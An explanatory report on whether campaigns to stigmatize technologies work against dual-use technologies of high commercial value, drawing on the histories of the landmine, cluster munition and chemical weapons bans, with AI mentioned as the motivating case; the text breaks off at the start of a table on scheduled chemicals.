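# Whether stigmatization campaigns can work against dual-use technologies with large commercial value

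## What does it mean to stigmatize a technology?

A stigmatization campaign is an organized effort to attach shame to a technology, some use of it, or its makers, so that others keep away. The best-known examples come from disarmament, where coalitions of charities, survivors and sympathetic governments have worked since the 1990s to discredit particular weapons. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, credits this movement with treaties banning antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

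Armies gave up landmines even though they still wanted them. *Entrapping Gulliver*, Adam Bower's study of American mine policy, begins with the puzzle of why the Obama administration announced in 2014 that the United States would adopt almost all of the global ban, despite longstanding military and political opposition at home. So shame can work on people who value a technology. But hardly anyone outside an army ever had a use for a landmine, whereas more than a billion people use artificial intelligence, and companies sell it for ordinary work. A campaign to stigmatize AI would have to contend with all those users and sellers, and it is an open question whether shame is strong enough for that.

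### Stigma, taboo and law

The modern idea of stigma comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 defined it as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting." *The Potential Stigmatizing Effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert 2018) applies the idea to weapons. It also uses a more detailed account by the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, which divides stigma into four parts: people label a difference; they link the label to a stereotype, usually a negative one; they separate "them" from "us"; and those who carry the label lose status and are treated worse. This happens only when the people doing the labeling have enough power to impose the label and its consequences.

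The loss of status matters most, because name-calling is easy to mistake for stigma. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, gives the example of the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt they seem. The index labels countries and even influences how much development aid they get, but Adler-Nissen holds that full stigmatization also requires status loss and discrimination. The line is a bit blurry here, since losing aid looks a lot like discrimination. Still, the example suggests that a useful test for any campaign is what the target has lost.

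Stigma also depends on who is judging. According to *Organizational Stigma* (Hudson, Patterson and Dong, 2025), it arises when an audience evaluates an organization's attributes or behavior, and audiences differ. A cigarette maker can be a disgrace to a doctor and a sound investment to a fund manager. Stigma, then, is a shared judgment that a thing or act is shameful, which also discredits those associated with it, and any description of it has to specify who shares that judgment.

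A taboo is stronger and rarer. It is a prohibition so widely accepted that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever they might gain. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that the taboo on nuclear weapons lies in people's beliefs about using them, so decades without nuclear war do not by themselves prove that a taboo exists. One sign of a real taboo is that nobody feels the need to defend it. Price (1995), in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, describes an example from the Hague peace conferences around 1900, where delegates accepted an article against poison without controversy or even substantive discussion.

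A legal prohibition is a rule in a treaty or statute. It can ban a technology outright, or it can be a purpose-based ban, which forbids the technology for a named purpose and leaves its other uses legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a purpose-based ban, so a country may keep chlorine to clean its water but not to gas soldiers.

Stigma, taboo and law often occur together, but each can exist without the others, so they are not stages of one process. Tobacco in the United States is heavily stigmatized, but it isn't banned and buying it isn't taboo. Aranda, Vaara and colleagues (2025), in *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, followed media coverage of the industry from 1980 to 2016 and found that the stigma kept growing but never became complete.

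The taboo against using nuclear weapons shows that a taboo can exist without a general law. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty explicitly outlawed their use. The World Court had found in 1996 that using them was "generally" unlawful, but could not say definitively whether this held for a state fighting for its survival. The taboo covered only use, and governments lost little standing by owning the weapons.

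Nuclear weapons show that a law against possession can exist without stigma. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids having the weapons as well as using them. No nuclear-armed state attended the negotiations, and Sauer and Reveraert show that these states regard their arsenals as a sign of status. Boris Johnson, as mayor of London, showed no shame about Britain's nuclear missiles when he warned that without them the country would look like "a kind of military capon."

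### How campaigners expect it to work

Pieced together from the disarmament cases, the method has six steps. Real campaigns run several of them at once.

A campaign begins by naming a category, which may not exist until someone names it. In the 1950s, American commanders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get them. Tannenwald argues that people had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, since it did not follow from the physics, and then had to maintain it as engineers built smaller bombs that made it look arbitrary.

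Then the campaign shows the victims, as campaigners against landmines did with photographs of people who had lost limbs. According to an article on the international relations website E-IR, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) put survivors, indigenous people and representatives of small states at the center of a conversation where they had long been marginalized. Showing victims shifts the debate from military arguments such as deterrence to the injuries the weapons cause, which are much harder to argue with.

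The next step is to link the target to something people already condemn. Scholars call this grafting. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, applied the term to the landmine campaign, which likened mines to weapons of mass destruction. Campaigns against commercial products usually draw the comparison with tobacco. Aranda and colleagues note that critics now describe sugar as the new tobacco and speak of the fossil fuel industry's "tobacco moment."

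The campaign then shames whoever keeps the technology. Officials from nuclear-armed states prefer to hear that the stigma applies only to the weapons, not to the states that own them, and most scholars have written about it that way too. Sauer and Reveraert think this makes no sense for the countries doing the shaming, since they want to change what the owners do. ICAN seems to have agreed, and directed the stigma at the weapons' defenders.

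The campaign also gets the norm written into law, whether or not the strongest states join. ICAN expected the 2017 treaty to work by changing what governments could respectably say and do, rather than through inspections or interdiction.

Finally, states that stay outside the law face social pressure. Bower describes how this happened to the United States over landmines, and calls the process rhetorical entrapment. Activists and American politicians drew officials into a long argument about harm to civilians and exploited gaps between what the officials said and did. Successive administrations made concessions to soften the criticism, and each concession made the remaining policy harder to defend.

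Stigma does not always keep states from leaving a treaty that bans a weapon. The International Human Rights Clinic records that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security.

Targets also fight back, and Sauer and Reveraert classify how. Some hide the discrediting fact, as Israel does when it neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Some blame an enemy, as India and Pakistan blame each other. Cuba turned American disapproval into a source of pride. And some deny that the stigma fits them, which can make a campaign backfire. When the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000, other European countries responded with boycotts and symbolic sanctions, and a Belgian minister urged people not to ski there. Austrians replied that they had voted freely. Many of them counted the end of the sanctions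 as a win, and the episode reduced their support for the European Union. Campaigners all want the target to accept the stigma, as Germany did after 1945 when it apologized and changed its behavior, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

### Four possible targets

"Stigmatizing a technology" can mean at least four different things, and campaigns often slide between them.

A campaign can stigmatize an object or only a use of it. Stigmatizing landmines themselves makes it disgraceful even to store them, whereas stigmatizing only their use leaves people free to keep them. Tannenwald describes a long contest over nuclear weapons between people who thought technology was morally neutral, so that everything depended on how it was used, and people who thought the weapons themselves were unacceptable. The second view largely won, but the stigma did not extend to possession.

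A campaign can also target a producer. Aranda and colleagues take up a distinction from business research between event stigma and core stigma. Event stigma follows an episode such as a bankruptcy and tends to pass. Core stigma attaches to what a company does every day, so an apology cannot remove it. A scandal at a firm may not affect the standing of its industry, so it would be a mistake to count stigma against the firm as stigma against the industry.

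The last target is a line of research, which a campaign can condemn before any product exists. ICAN has published reports on universities involved in the nuclear weapons complex and on companies that invest in producing the weapons, and the International Human Rights Clinic says that both sets of reports inspired local protests. Research is probably the hardest of the four targets to stigmatize, because the victims are hypothetical and researchers can always point to other results the work might yield.

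### Single-purpose and dual-use

A single-purpose weapon has no significant civilian use. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, in a broader sense that also covers AI and chemicals related to tobacco, both beneficial and harmful ones. The difference is one of degree. An antipersonnel landmine is close to single-purpose, but its explosive, plastic casing and switch all have civilian buyers. A finished nuclear warhead has only a military use, but the uranium industry that supplies its material also fuels power stations. Whether a technology counts as dual-use therefore depends largely on whether one is describing the weapon, its ingredients or the knowledge of how to make it.

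Governments use this vagueness. Price notes that the United States used riot-control agents and defoliants in Vietnam while maintaining that this was not chemical warfare. The claim was easier to make because police used similar agents on crowds and farmers used weedkillers. Distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones) and integration (how widely armies and the economy rely on the technology) strongly affect how easily governments can make such arguments.

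### What would count as success

People who say that a campaign "worked" may mean very different things by it. Five outcomes, in rising order, make the claim easier to check:

1. Public disapproval. People think worse of the technology or its makers, whether or not they act on it.
2. Withdrawal by some firms or investors. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a study of American nuclear power companies from 1970 to 2000, asks when firms in a stigmatized line of business reduce or end their involvement, as opposed to merely tending their image.
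3. Legal restriction, by statute or treaty.
4. Restraint by states that have not signed. The American announcement on landmines in 2014 belongs here.
5. An end to development. Nobody builds the thing or tries to improve it, in secret or otherwise.

The order reflects how much has changed, and a campaign need not reach the outcomes in sequence. For example, a legislature can restrict a product that most people like. Reaching an outcome also doesn't show that stigma caused it. An old rival explanation is that governments ban only the weapons they can do without. M. W. Royse, whom Price cites, wrote in 1928 that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness." Tannenwald's history is evidence against the strong form of this view, because the nuclear taboo developed partly against the wishes of the United States, which for years wanted to stay free to use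 a weapon it considered very effective. The explanation may still be right in any single case, so it helps to check whether the target had already lost its value before the shaming began.

### Why commercial value might matter

Royse's rule has a commercial version: the more money a technology makes, the less likely anyone is to give it up. There are four reasons to take it seriously.

A profitable technology has more defenders. Even nuclear arsenals have defenders, and Sauer and Reveraert mention the military, scientific and industrial organizations that want to keep their budgets and personnel. A profitable industry also has shareholders, employees and suppliers to defend it, and money to spend on its defense. American tobacco companies contested each new charge against them, first disputing whether smoking was harmful and later who was responsible for the harm. Aranda and colleagues credit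 this resistance with slowing the stigma over decades.

People who find a commercially valuable technology helpful every day have a personal reason to doubt that it is shameful, and a campaign that shames the technology may seem to shame them as well. Governments collect tax on its sales, which gives them a reason to hesitate before banning it.

A commercial product is also easier to relabel. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, studied the global arms industry between 1996 and 2007 and found that belonging to a stigmatized category does not automatically bring a firm disapproval. Firms that straddle several categories divide their critics' attention, an effect that an earlier abstract of the study calls stigma dilution. By this logic, a company that makes both missiles and airliners should face less disapproval than one that makes only missiles.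 If that holds even for arms makers, a company whose products are mostly harmless should face less still.

Dependence on commerce also makes a technology vulnerable to stigma. An army that wants landmines needs only a budget and an order from above, while a company needs customers, lenders and staff, any of whom can decide not to be associated with it. Research on stigmatized organizations finds that they do lose supporters and access to resources this way. A campaign against a commercial technology therefore has to persuade more people than a campaign against a weapon, but it can do some damage without persuading any government.

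## How did stigma work against landmines and cluster munitions?

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on them or pulls a tripwire. Armies laid them by the million in the twentieth century to guard borders and slow attackers, and for most of that time they were an ordinary weapon. In December 1997 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, which forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or trade the mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had pushed for the treaty, had formed only five years earlier.

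### How mines became shameful

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe three beliefs that the campaigners had to overturn: that mines were legal and unremarkable, that they were defensive and therefore legitimate, and that armies could not do without them. Critics had called mines barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared in the nineteenth century, but that objection had faded. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* notes that when governments negotiated a protocol on mines in 1980, they regulated antipersonnel mines but did not prohibit them.

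The campaign started with medical evidence. Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet* traces it to a trip the group made to Cambodia with the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch. The team included an orthopedic surgeon. Both organizations and the Red Cross then published field hospital data on how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) put the toll at more than 26,000 people a year and said that almost all were civilians, usually hurt after the fighting had stopped.

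The claim that civilians were the likeliest victims mattered because the laws of war forbid weapons that inherently strike civilians and soldiers without distinction. But it was one of the weaker claims, and Rosert and Sauer say campaigners made it "despite data to the contrary."

Photographs and survivors such as Tun Channareth showed the public the people behind the figures. Channareth stepped on a mine near the Thai-Cambodian border in 1982 and cut off part of a leg with an axe so that a friend could carry him thirty kilometers to a medical post. Campaigners also added up the economic costs of mines. Some models sold for $3, while the United Nations estimated that clearing a single mine cost between $300 and $1,000, and farmers could not work a mined field until it was cleared.

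Campaigners also compared mines to weapons of mass destruction. They argued that mines, like nuclear or chemical weapons, threatened large numbers of people, killed indiscriminately and tended to escape their users' control. People already thought that nobody should use weapons of mass destruction under any circumstances. If mines belonged in the same category, no rules for laying them responsibly could make their use acceptable.

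Campaigners also challenged the military's case for landmines, with help from retired generals. Fifteen retired American officers told President Clinton in a 1996 newspaper advertisement that mines were "not essential." One of them was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, had already said, "We kill more Americans with our mines than we do anybody else." In 1997 Democracy Now!'s *Landmines* covered a report, based on studies in the Pentagon's archives, that American-made mines had killed or maimed tens of thousands of American soldiers in Korea and Vietnam. Other studies found that mines had little offensive value and barely affected who won a war.

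The Pentagon responded that better mines would solve the problem. After Vietnam it had developed "smart" mines that blow themselves up after a set period, usually between four and forty-eight hours, and it wanted to keep these while getting rid of most of its older "dumb" mines. The argument was reasonable, since a mine that destroys itself within two days does not maim a farmer ten years later. Even one of the firms that agreed to stop supplying parts advised Human Rights Watch to leave smart mines until later. The campaigners refused to exempt them. If they had accepted that the problem was the design, every government could have promised a better one, and mines would have remained a respectable weapon.

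Officials also tried to remove a weapon from the landmine category. The Claymore mine can work with a tripwire, but a soldier can also set it off by remote control. As the campaign grew, the Pentagon stopped calling the Claymore a landmine and started calling it a "command-detonated munition."

### A treaty for the willing

Governments first took up mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN forum that works by consensus, so a single major military power can block a ban. The forum banned blinding lasers in 1995, after the United States came to accept a ban. Its review conference of 1995 and 1996 produced only new restrictions on mines, which treated smart and dumb mines differently.

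The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, responded by opening separate negotiations in 1996. Only states that openly supported a ban got full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle any disagreement. China, India and Russia did not take part. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Washington, the United States first ignored the process and then proposed five amendments that would have weakened the treaty. The other participants rejected them. The negotiations took fourteen months.

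Leaving the consensus forum let the campaigners win a complete ban that covered smart mines, but it also left some of the largest armies outside the treaty. The treaty could not bind those armies, so any effect on their behavior had to come through reputation.

### Cluster munitions as "de facto landmines"

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many bomblets over a wide area. Some fail to explode, and a child or returning refugee may set one off years later. Campaigners therefore called the unexploded bomblets "de facto landmines." This comparison worked because landmines were by then stigmatized, whereas ten years earlier campaigners had to compare landmines themselves to weapons of mass destruction.

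The diplomacy on cluster munitions also followed the same pattern as the diplomacy on landmines. The UN forum failed to agree on a ban, Norway led a separate process, and delegates adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

The comparison was only partly fair, because mines are designed to lie in place until someone sets them off, whereas bomblets do so only when they malfunction. Better engineering could therefore again be offered as a solution. Textron, an American conglomerate that also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, sold a cluster bomb called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon as a safer kind, and in 2003 the *Boston Globe* headlined an article about it "Making a more humane bomb." According to the Dutch peace organization PAX, the 2008 convention still bans it, like other cluster bombs.

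### Shaming the suppliers

The mine campaign also targeted companies, and ran into a small version of the dual-use problem. No American firm made a mine from beginning to end. The Pentagon hired a main contractor, which bought parts from many other firms, and the same chips and capacitors also went into pagers and refrigerators.

Human Rights Watch used court documents, invoices and contract records to identify 47 companies that had worked on mines, their parts or the systems that deliver them. It wrote to them to announce an effort "aimed at stigmatizing companies involved in the production of antipersonnel mines" and asked them to renounce the business. By April 1997, 17 had agreed, 17 had refused in writing and 13 had not replied in writing.

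Motorola was the first company to act. In a 1995 film, a Khmer Rouge guerrilla in Cambodia unscrewed the cap of a Chinese mine and revealed a Motorola chip inside. The company investigated, and in July 1996 it promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling any part intended for an antipersonnel mine. It then sent its subsidiaries a forty-page manual on how to comply. Several smaller companies copied the wording of Motorola's promise into their own letters.

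Motorola could afford the promise because its wording ruled out only one use of its chips, so the company could go on selling the same chips to everybody else. Vishay, which made electronic components, refused to promise even this, saying it often did not know who bought its parts or why.

Human Rights Watch concluded that no American company earned a significant part of its income from mines. Its figures for the best-known firms mostly support that, although many of the contracts also covered antitank mines.

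| Company | Mine business on record | Answer in 1996–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola | Electronic parts, value unknown | Renounced |
| General Electric | $667,000 in contracts, 1989–92, and plastic powder for an Italian mine maker | Declined |
| Raytheon | Transistors, as a "minor supplier," in a business it had since sold | Declined |
| Lockheed Martin | $52.4 million in contracts at its New Jersey operation, 1985–90 | Declined |
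| Alliant Techsystems | $336 million in contracts, 1985–95 | Declined |

Alliant, the largest contractor, had the most to lose, at roughly $30 million a year, not counting its subsidiaries. It told Human Rights Watch to stigmatize governments that broke international law instead. But lost revenue doesn't explain the other refusals well. General Electric would have given up almost nothing. Raytheon, which had already left the business, wrote that it did not generally renounce whole lines of business. AAI, a defense contractor, said it had no intention of making mines but asked Human Rights Watch not to list it among the companies that had renounced them. These firms may have worried about setting a precedent or annoying the Pentagon, whose other business was worth far more to them than any mine contract.

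A company could be vulnerable through its owners. Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker in Utah, at first kept open the possibility of supplying mine parts again. The Norwegian government owned most of its parent company and had banned mine production at home. Norwegian reporters asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary get around the ban, and within days Dyno Nobel had renounced the business.

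It is hard to credit the campaign with ending American production. Multinational Monitor, a magazine about corporate conduct, noted that the United States was making no antipersonnel mines at the time because its stockpiles were full. The last contracts had run out in late 1996, and the Pentagon planned no purchases before 2005. The campaign was therefore asking firms to give up only future orders that might never come, and more than half of them still refused.

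The campaign made little further progress with the companies that had held out. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* records that the organization wrote to 27 of them again in April 2000. One, the defense contractor Quantic Industries, had changed its position, but General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant had not. American production did not restart in those years, although the largest suppliers had kept their right to take part in it.

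### Shaming the investors

The campaign against cluster munitions also targeted banks and pension funds. PAX published a yearly report on who was investing in the manufacturers and pressed those investors to pull out. The reports repeatedly named Textron as a manufacturer. Norway's government pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, had excluded the company by 2009.

On August 30, 2016, Textron announced that it would stop making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. Abramson and Jensen report in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* that this was the last cluster munition in production in the United States. The United States had not joined the convention, so no law required Textron to stop.

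Textron told regulators that orders had fallen, and did not blame its investors. In the filing, quoted by the trade publication Inside Defense, the company said that the weapon had relied on foreign customers, that each sale needed approval from the executive branch and Congress, and that "the current political environment" made approval hard to get. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production* mentions a hold on cluster bomb shipments that May. A Textron spokesman still defended the product in ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016), calling it "a smart, reliable air-to-ground weapon" that complied with American law and policy.

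The pressure Textron described came through its customers and their export licenses. Stigma may well have made those licenses harder to get, and PAX's campaign helped keep the weapon controversial, but it would be an overstatement to say that divestment forced the company out.

Textron's cluster bomb was also a small part of its business. Textron's *Fact Book* (2017) shows that the whole Textron Systems division, which sold many other things, brought in 13 percent of group revenue. Textron reported 2016 revenue of $1.76 billion for the division but gave no separate figure for the bomb. Defense Daily (2016) reported that the company expected $110 million to $140 million in restructuring charges, largely because of its decision to stop making the bomb. Still, Textron could drop the bomb and remain much the same company, which a firm that made little else could not have done.

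### Did the bans only remove useless weapons?

Royse's old rule holds that governments ban only the weapons they can do without. If that is right, campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had an easy task. The history gives the rule some support. The Pentagon was not buying new antipersonnel mines, and prominent retired commanders called them a hazard to their own side.

The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that landmines and cluster munitions came to look useless partly because of the campaigns against them. In *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility* (2010), she writes that the weapons' usefulness was itself in dispute. Before the campaigns, armies could use them without explaining why. Campaigners documented the harm and questioned the benefit until armies had to show that the weapons were both necessary and safe. *Weapons prohibitions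 through immanent critique* (Petrova 2018) adds that campaigners did this by holding armies to principles the armies already professed, such as sparing civilians.

The Pentagon's actions support Petrova, since it clearly did not consider mines obsolete. It spent $1.68 billion on scatterable mine systems, including antitank mines, between 1983 and 1992, and it lobbied against the ban.

Her reply refutes the claim that only obsolete weapons get banned, but not the weaker claim that governments must first believe they can manage without the weapon. The campaigners seem to have believed something similar, since they put so much effort into military studies. Such studies may be less necessary once moral opposition has taken hold. Survey research described in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* found that greater effectiveness strongly raises support for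 weapons that people consider legitimate, but has much less effect on support for weapons they already object to on moral grounds. However, those surveys measured public opinion, and a government that expects an invasion may weigh effectiveness and morality differently.

### Restraint outside the treaties

For about twenty-five years, the stigma against antipersonnel mines reached well beyond the states that had signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Rosert and Sauer credit the treaty with almost completely halting the use, production and trade of these mines, partly because states outside it also complied. According to the International Human Rights Clinic, 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

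Exports changed first. The United States exported 4.4 million antipersonnel mines between 1969 and 1992, when Congress passed a one-year moratorium that it kept renewing. By early 1997 more than fifty countries had said they would not export mines, and Human Rights Watch knew of no major exports anywhere in more than two years. The trade had some commercial value. Smart mines could cost fifty times as much as dumb ones, and five countries bought at least $24.7 million worth of American scatterable mines between 1985 and 1992. Governments gave up the trade before any treaty required it, so the end of exports is better evidence for stigma than the end of American production, which full stockpiles explain more simply.

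### When states felt threatened

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed in 2024 to send antipersonnel mines. The United States belonged to neither treaty, but most of its European allies belonged to both. The International Human Rights Clinic observes that some European states have been more tolerant of arms transfers to Ukraine than of transfers elsewhere. Their disapproval of a weapon apparently depended on who was using it and against whom.

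Members began to leave in 2025. The five countries that have quit the Mine Ban Treaty (Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states) all border Russia. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ukraine suspended its obligations under the mine treaty in July 2025, a move the clinic calls unlawful.

An opinion article on the defense website 19FortyFive argues for leaving the treaties. It says that a vulnerable state acts irrationally if it gives up useful weapons while its adversary keeps them, and that the treaties now constrain only Western democracies. The clinic answers that a ban keeps such weapons out of an enemy's arsenal. That works between members, but Russia never joined, so its neighbors were not getting that benefit. A better reply is the one retired American generals gave in 1996, that a modern army has enough other weapons to manage without mines, but five governments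 that expected to fight on their own soil were unwilling to rely on that.

By late 2026 the damage was visible. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines, and at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) included a plea for all countries to commit to preventing further use. The casualties are poor evidence of the withdrawals' effect, though. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty. Members also kept clearing and destroying mines. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearing charity MAG, gives 2025 totals of 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed and 163 square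 kilometers of land cleared.

Profit had very little to do with the withdrawals. The mine business was small even when the Pentagon was buying, and all five governments gave national security as their reason. Fear overcame the stigma without help from any large industry. It probably also undid part of the campaigners' original case, because a government that has decided it needs mines no longer accepts that they are useless, which leaves only the moral objection.

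The withdrawals also suggest that mines never became taboo in the strict sense. Governments that had called the weapon unacceptable for years openly discussed bringing it back, and then did so. But most members stayed in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

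## How were chemical and blinding laser weapons banned while chemistry and lasers stayed legal?

Governments could ban landmines outright because nobody outside an army needs them, but the chemicals used as poison gas also have civilian uses. Chlorine, the first gas to kill soldiers in large numbers, disinfects drinking water, and phosgene, which killed many more, is used to make plastics. Almost every government has given up chemical weapons, but the ban covers chemicals only when they are meant for use as weapons, so companies still make chlorine and phosgene in large quantities. Governments took most of the twentieth century to find wording for such a ban, although gas had been considered disgraceful long before then.

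### How gas came to seem uncivilized

Richard Price's history of the chemical weapons taboo begins at The Hague in 1899, when governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases." In BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, a radio interview, Price calls the ban "almost a throwaway" because no army had such shells yet. The United States rejected it. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* records that an American commissioner noticed a tendency to "attach odium" to the country's view, so refusing the ban was already slightly disreputable before anyone had built the weapon.

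The ban failed its first test. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* points out that this got around a rule about projectiles. Both sides were soon also firing gas shells, which nobody could reconcile with the declaration.

Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, doubts that gas became taboo because it was so horrible, since people who had lived through gas attacks disagreed about them. Wilfred Owen wrote a famous poem about a man choking on gas, but the soldiers in *All Quiet on the Western Front* fear tanks more than gas. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been gassed, thought gas more humane than conventional weapons, and in 1926 the American Legion called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare." General Amos Fries, later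 head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, believed that "civilized nations should not hesitate to use" it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Chemical Weapons*.

Price gives more weight to the half-forgotten declaration of 1899. People objected to other weapons only when armies used them in certain ways, such as against civilians or the shipwrecked. But they argued over any use of gas, even against soldiers, because the declaration had already singled it out. Price writes in Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo* that most new weapons since the crossbow have met with outrage and then acceptance, but that gas was never accepted.

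The word "civilized" came into the law at a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922. A conference subcommittee concluded that nobody could stop research on new gases or restrict the manufacture of old ones, which had more and more peacetime uses. It would support only a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of noncombatants. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts that the American delegation then overrode the subcommittee. The delegation's advisers had grouped gas with poisoning wells and spreading disease, and called chemical warfare "abhorrent to civilization." Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted an article stating that "the general opinion of the civilized world" had justly condemned the use of gas in war.

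The advisers grafted gas onto the existing taboo against poison, and landmine campaigners later used the same method. Root's sentence exaggerated how far military men agreed, but it was closer to the views of the American public, which almost unanimously supported a ban in a 1922 poll cited by The New York Review of Books. It also meant that any government that wanted gas had to explain why it stood outside the civilized world. The Washington treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines. But delegates reused Root's wording in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of gas and germ weapons in war and is still in force.

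The word "civilized" also implied that some people were uncivilized. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) notes that Spain used chemical agents against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927. In a blog post on Syria, Price observes that governments tended to protest less when armies used gas outside the industrialized world. Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s, first on Iranian soldiers and then on its own Kurdish citizens, drew a weak response for years.

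In the Second World War the major powers did not use gas against each other's armies, although nearly everyone had expected them to. Fear of retaliation was a large part of the reason, but the old bans also mattered because they had made leaders reluctant to pay for preparations. The Americans and the Germans each felt poorly equipped for a gas war and assumed the enemy was better prepared. Price also credits luck, since Britain might have used gas against a German landing that never came. Afterward, people took the restraint as proof that gas was exceptionally wicked. In US Senate debates about Iraq, speakers argued that even Hitler had not used it, which was true only of the battlefield. Because civilians rarely saw gas attacks, they never got used to them the way they got used to bombing.

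### Why the shame stayed on the weapon

The delegates at Geneva in 1925 were negotiating a treaty on the arms trade and did not set out to spare the chemical industry. The American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed banning exports of gases intended for war, which required someone to specify which gases those were.

The experts they consulted said it was impossible. André Mayer of the Collège de France reported that most of the substances were common materials, made in large quantities for peacetime needs, and that making them differed little from making medicines. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University warned that ordinary chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight." An export ban would also have been unfair, because countries with a chemical industry could have kept supplying themselves while countries without one would have had no way to retaliate. The Italian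 general who reported for the military committee called an export ban an "illusory method" and recommended that all countries promise not to use gas.

The delegates condemned the use of gas because they could not control the gas itself. This turned out to suit industry well, because the forbidden act was one that armies commit, and a company that sold chlorine to waterworks did not violate the ban. The Washington advisers had already drawn a similar distinction when they called chemical warfare an "improper use of science," which implies that science has proper uses.

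The protocol was weak because it left governments free to make and store gas. Many also reserved the right to use it against any country that used it first or had not joined, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first against other members.

A disarmament conference returned to the problem in 1932. Its committee on chemical weapons reasoned that chemicals are weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them" (League of Nations, *Report to the General Commission*, 1932). The committee refused to list banned substances, because chemists would keep discovering new ones, and instead defined them by their harmful effects on living things. It also covered tear gas in war but accepted that police might use it. The Soviet delegation objected that banning use was secondary and that governments should ban peacetime preparations, including as many lethal substances as possible.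 The conference failed, but Zanders traces the central rule of today's ban to the League's technical work.

### Inside the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Soviet objection had some merit, and governments eventually addressed half of it. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (1993), in force since 1997, bans members from making or keeping chemical weapons, as well as using them, and requires them to destroy their stocks. By July 2021 it had 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

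A treaty that bans possession of chemical weapons has to define them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, publishes the definition. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

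The permitted purposes cover industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities. They also include protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement (including riot control), and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel. The definition separately covers shells and equipment designed to deliver toxic chemicals, which are much closer to single-purpose weapons.

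The treaty treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose. Because the rule depends on purpose, the treaty can leave industry alone, and the drafters did not have to ban any useful substance. The rule also covers any new poison as soon as it exists, so a state cannot escape it by inventing one.

Inspectors cannot visit every site that holds toxic chemicals, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, to guide inspections. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons." Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no ordinary use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that have some commercial use but pose more risk than those on Schedule 3, which industry makes in bulk. A chemical can be put on Schedule 3 because someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, according to NACWC's *Annexure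 on Chemicals*, published by India's national authority for the treaty.

| Chemical | Ordinary use | Schedule | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|---|
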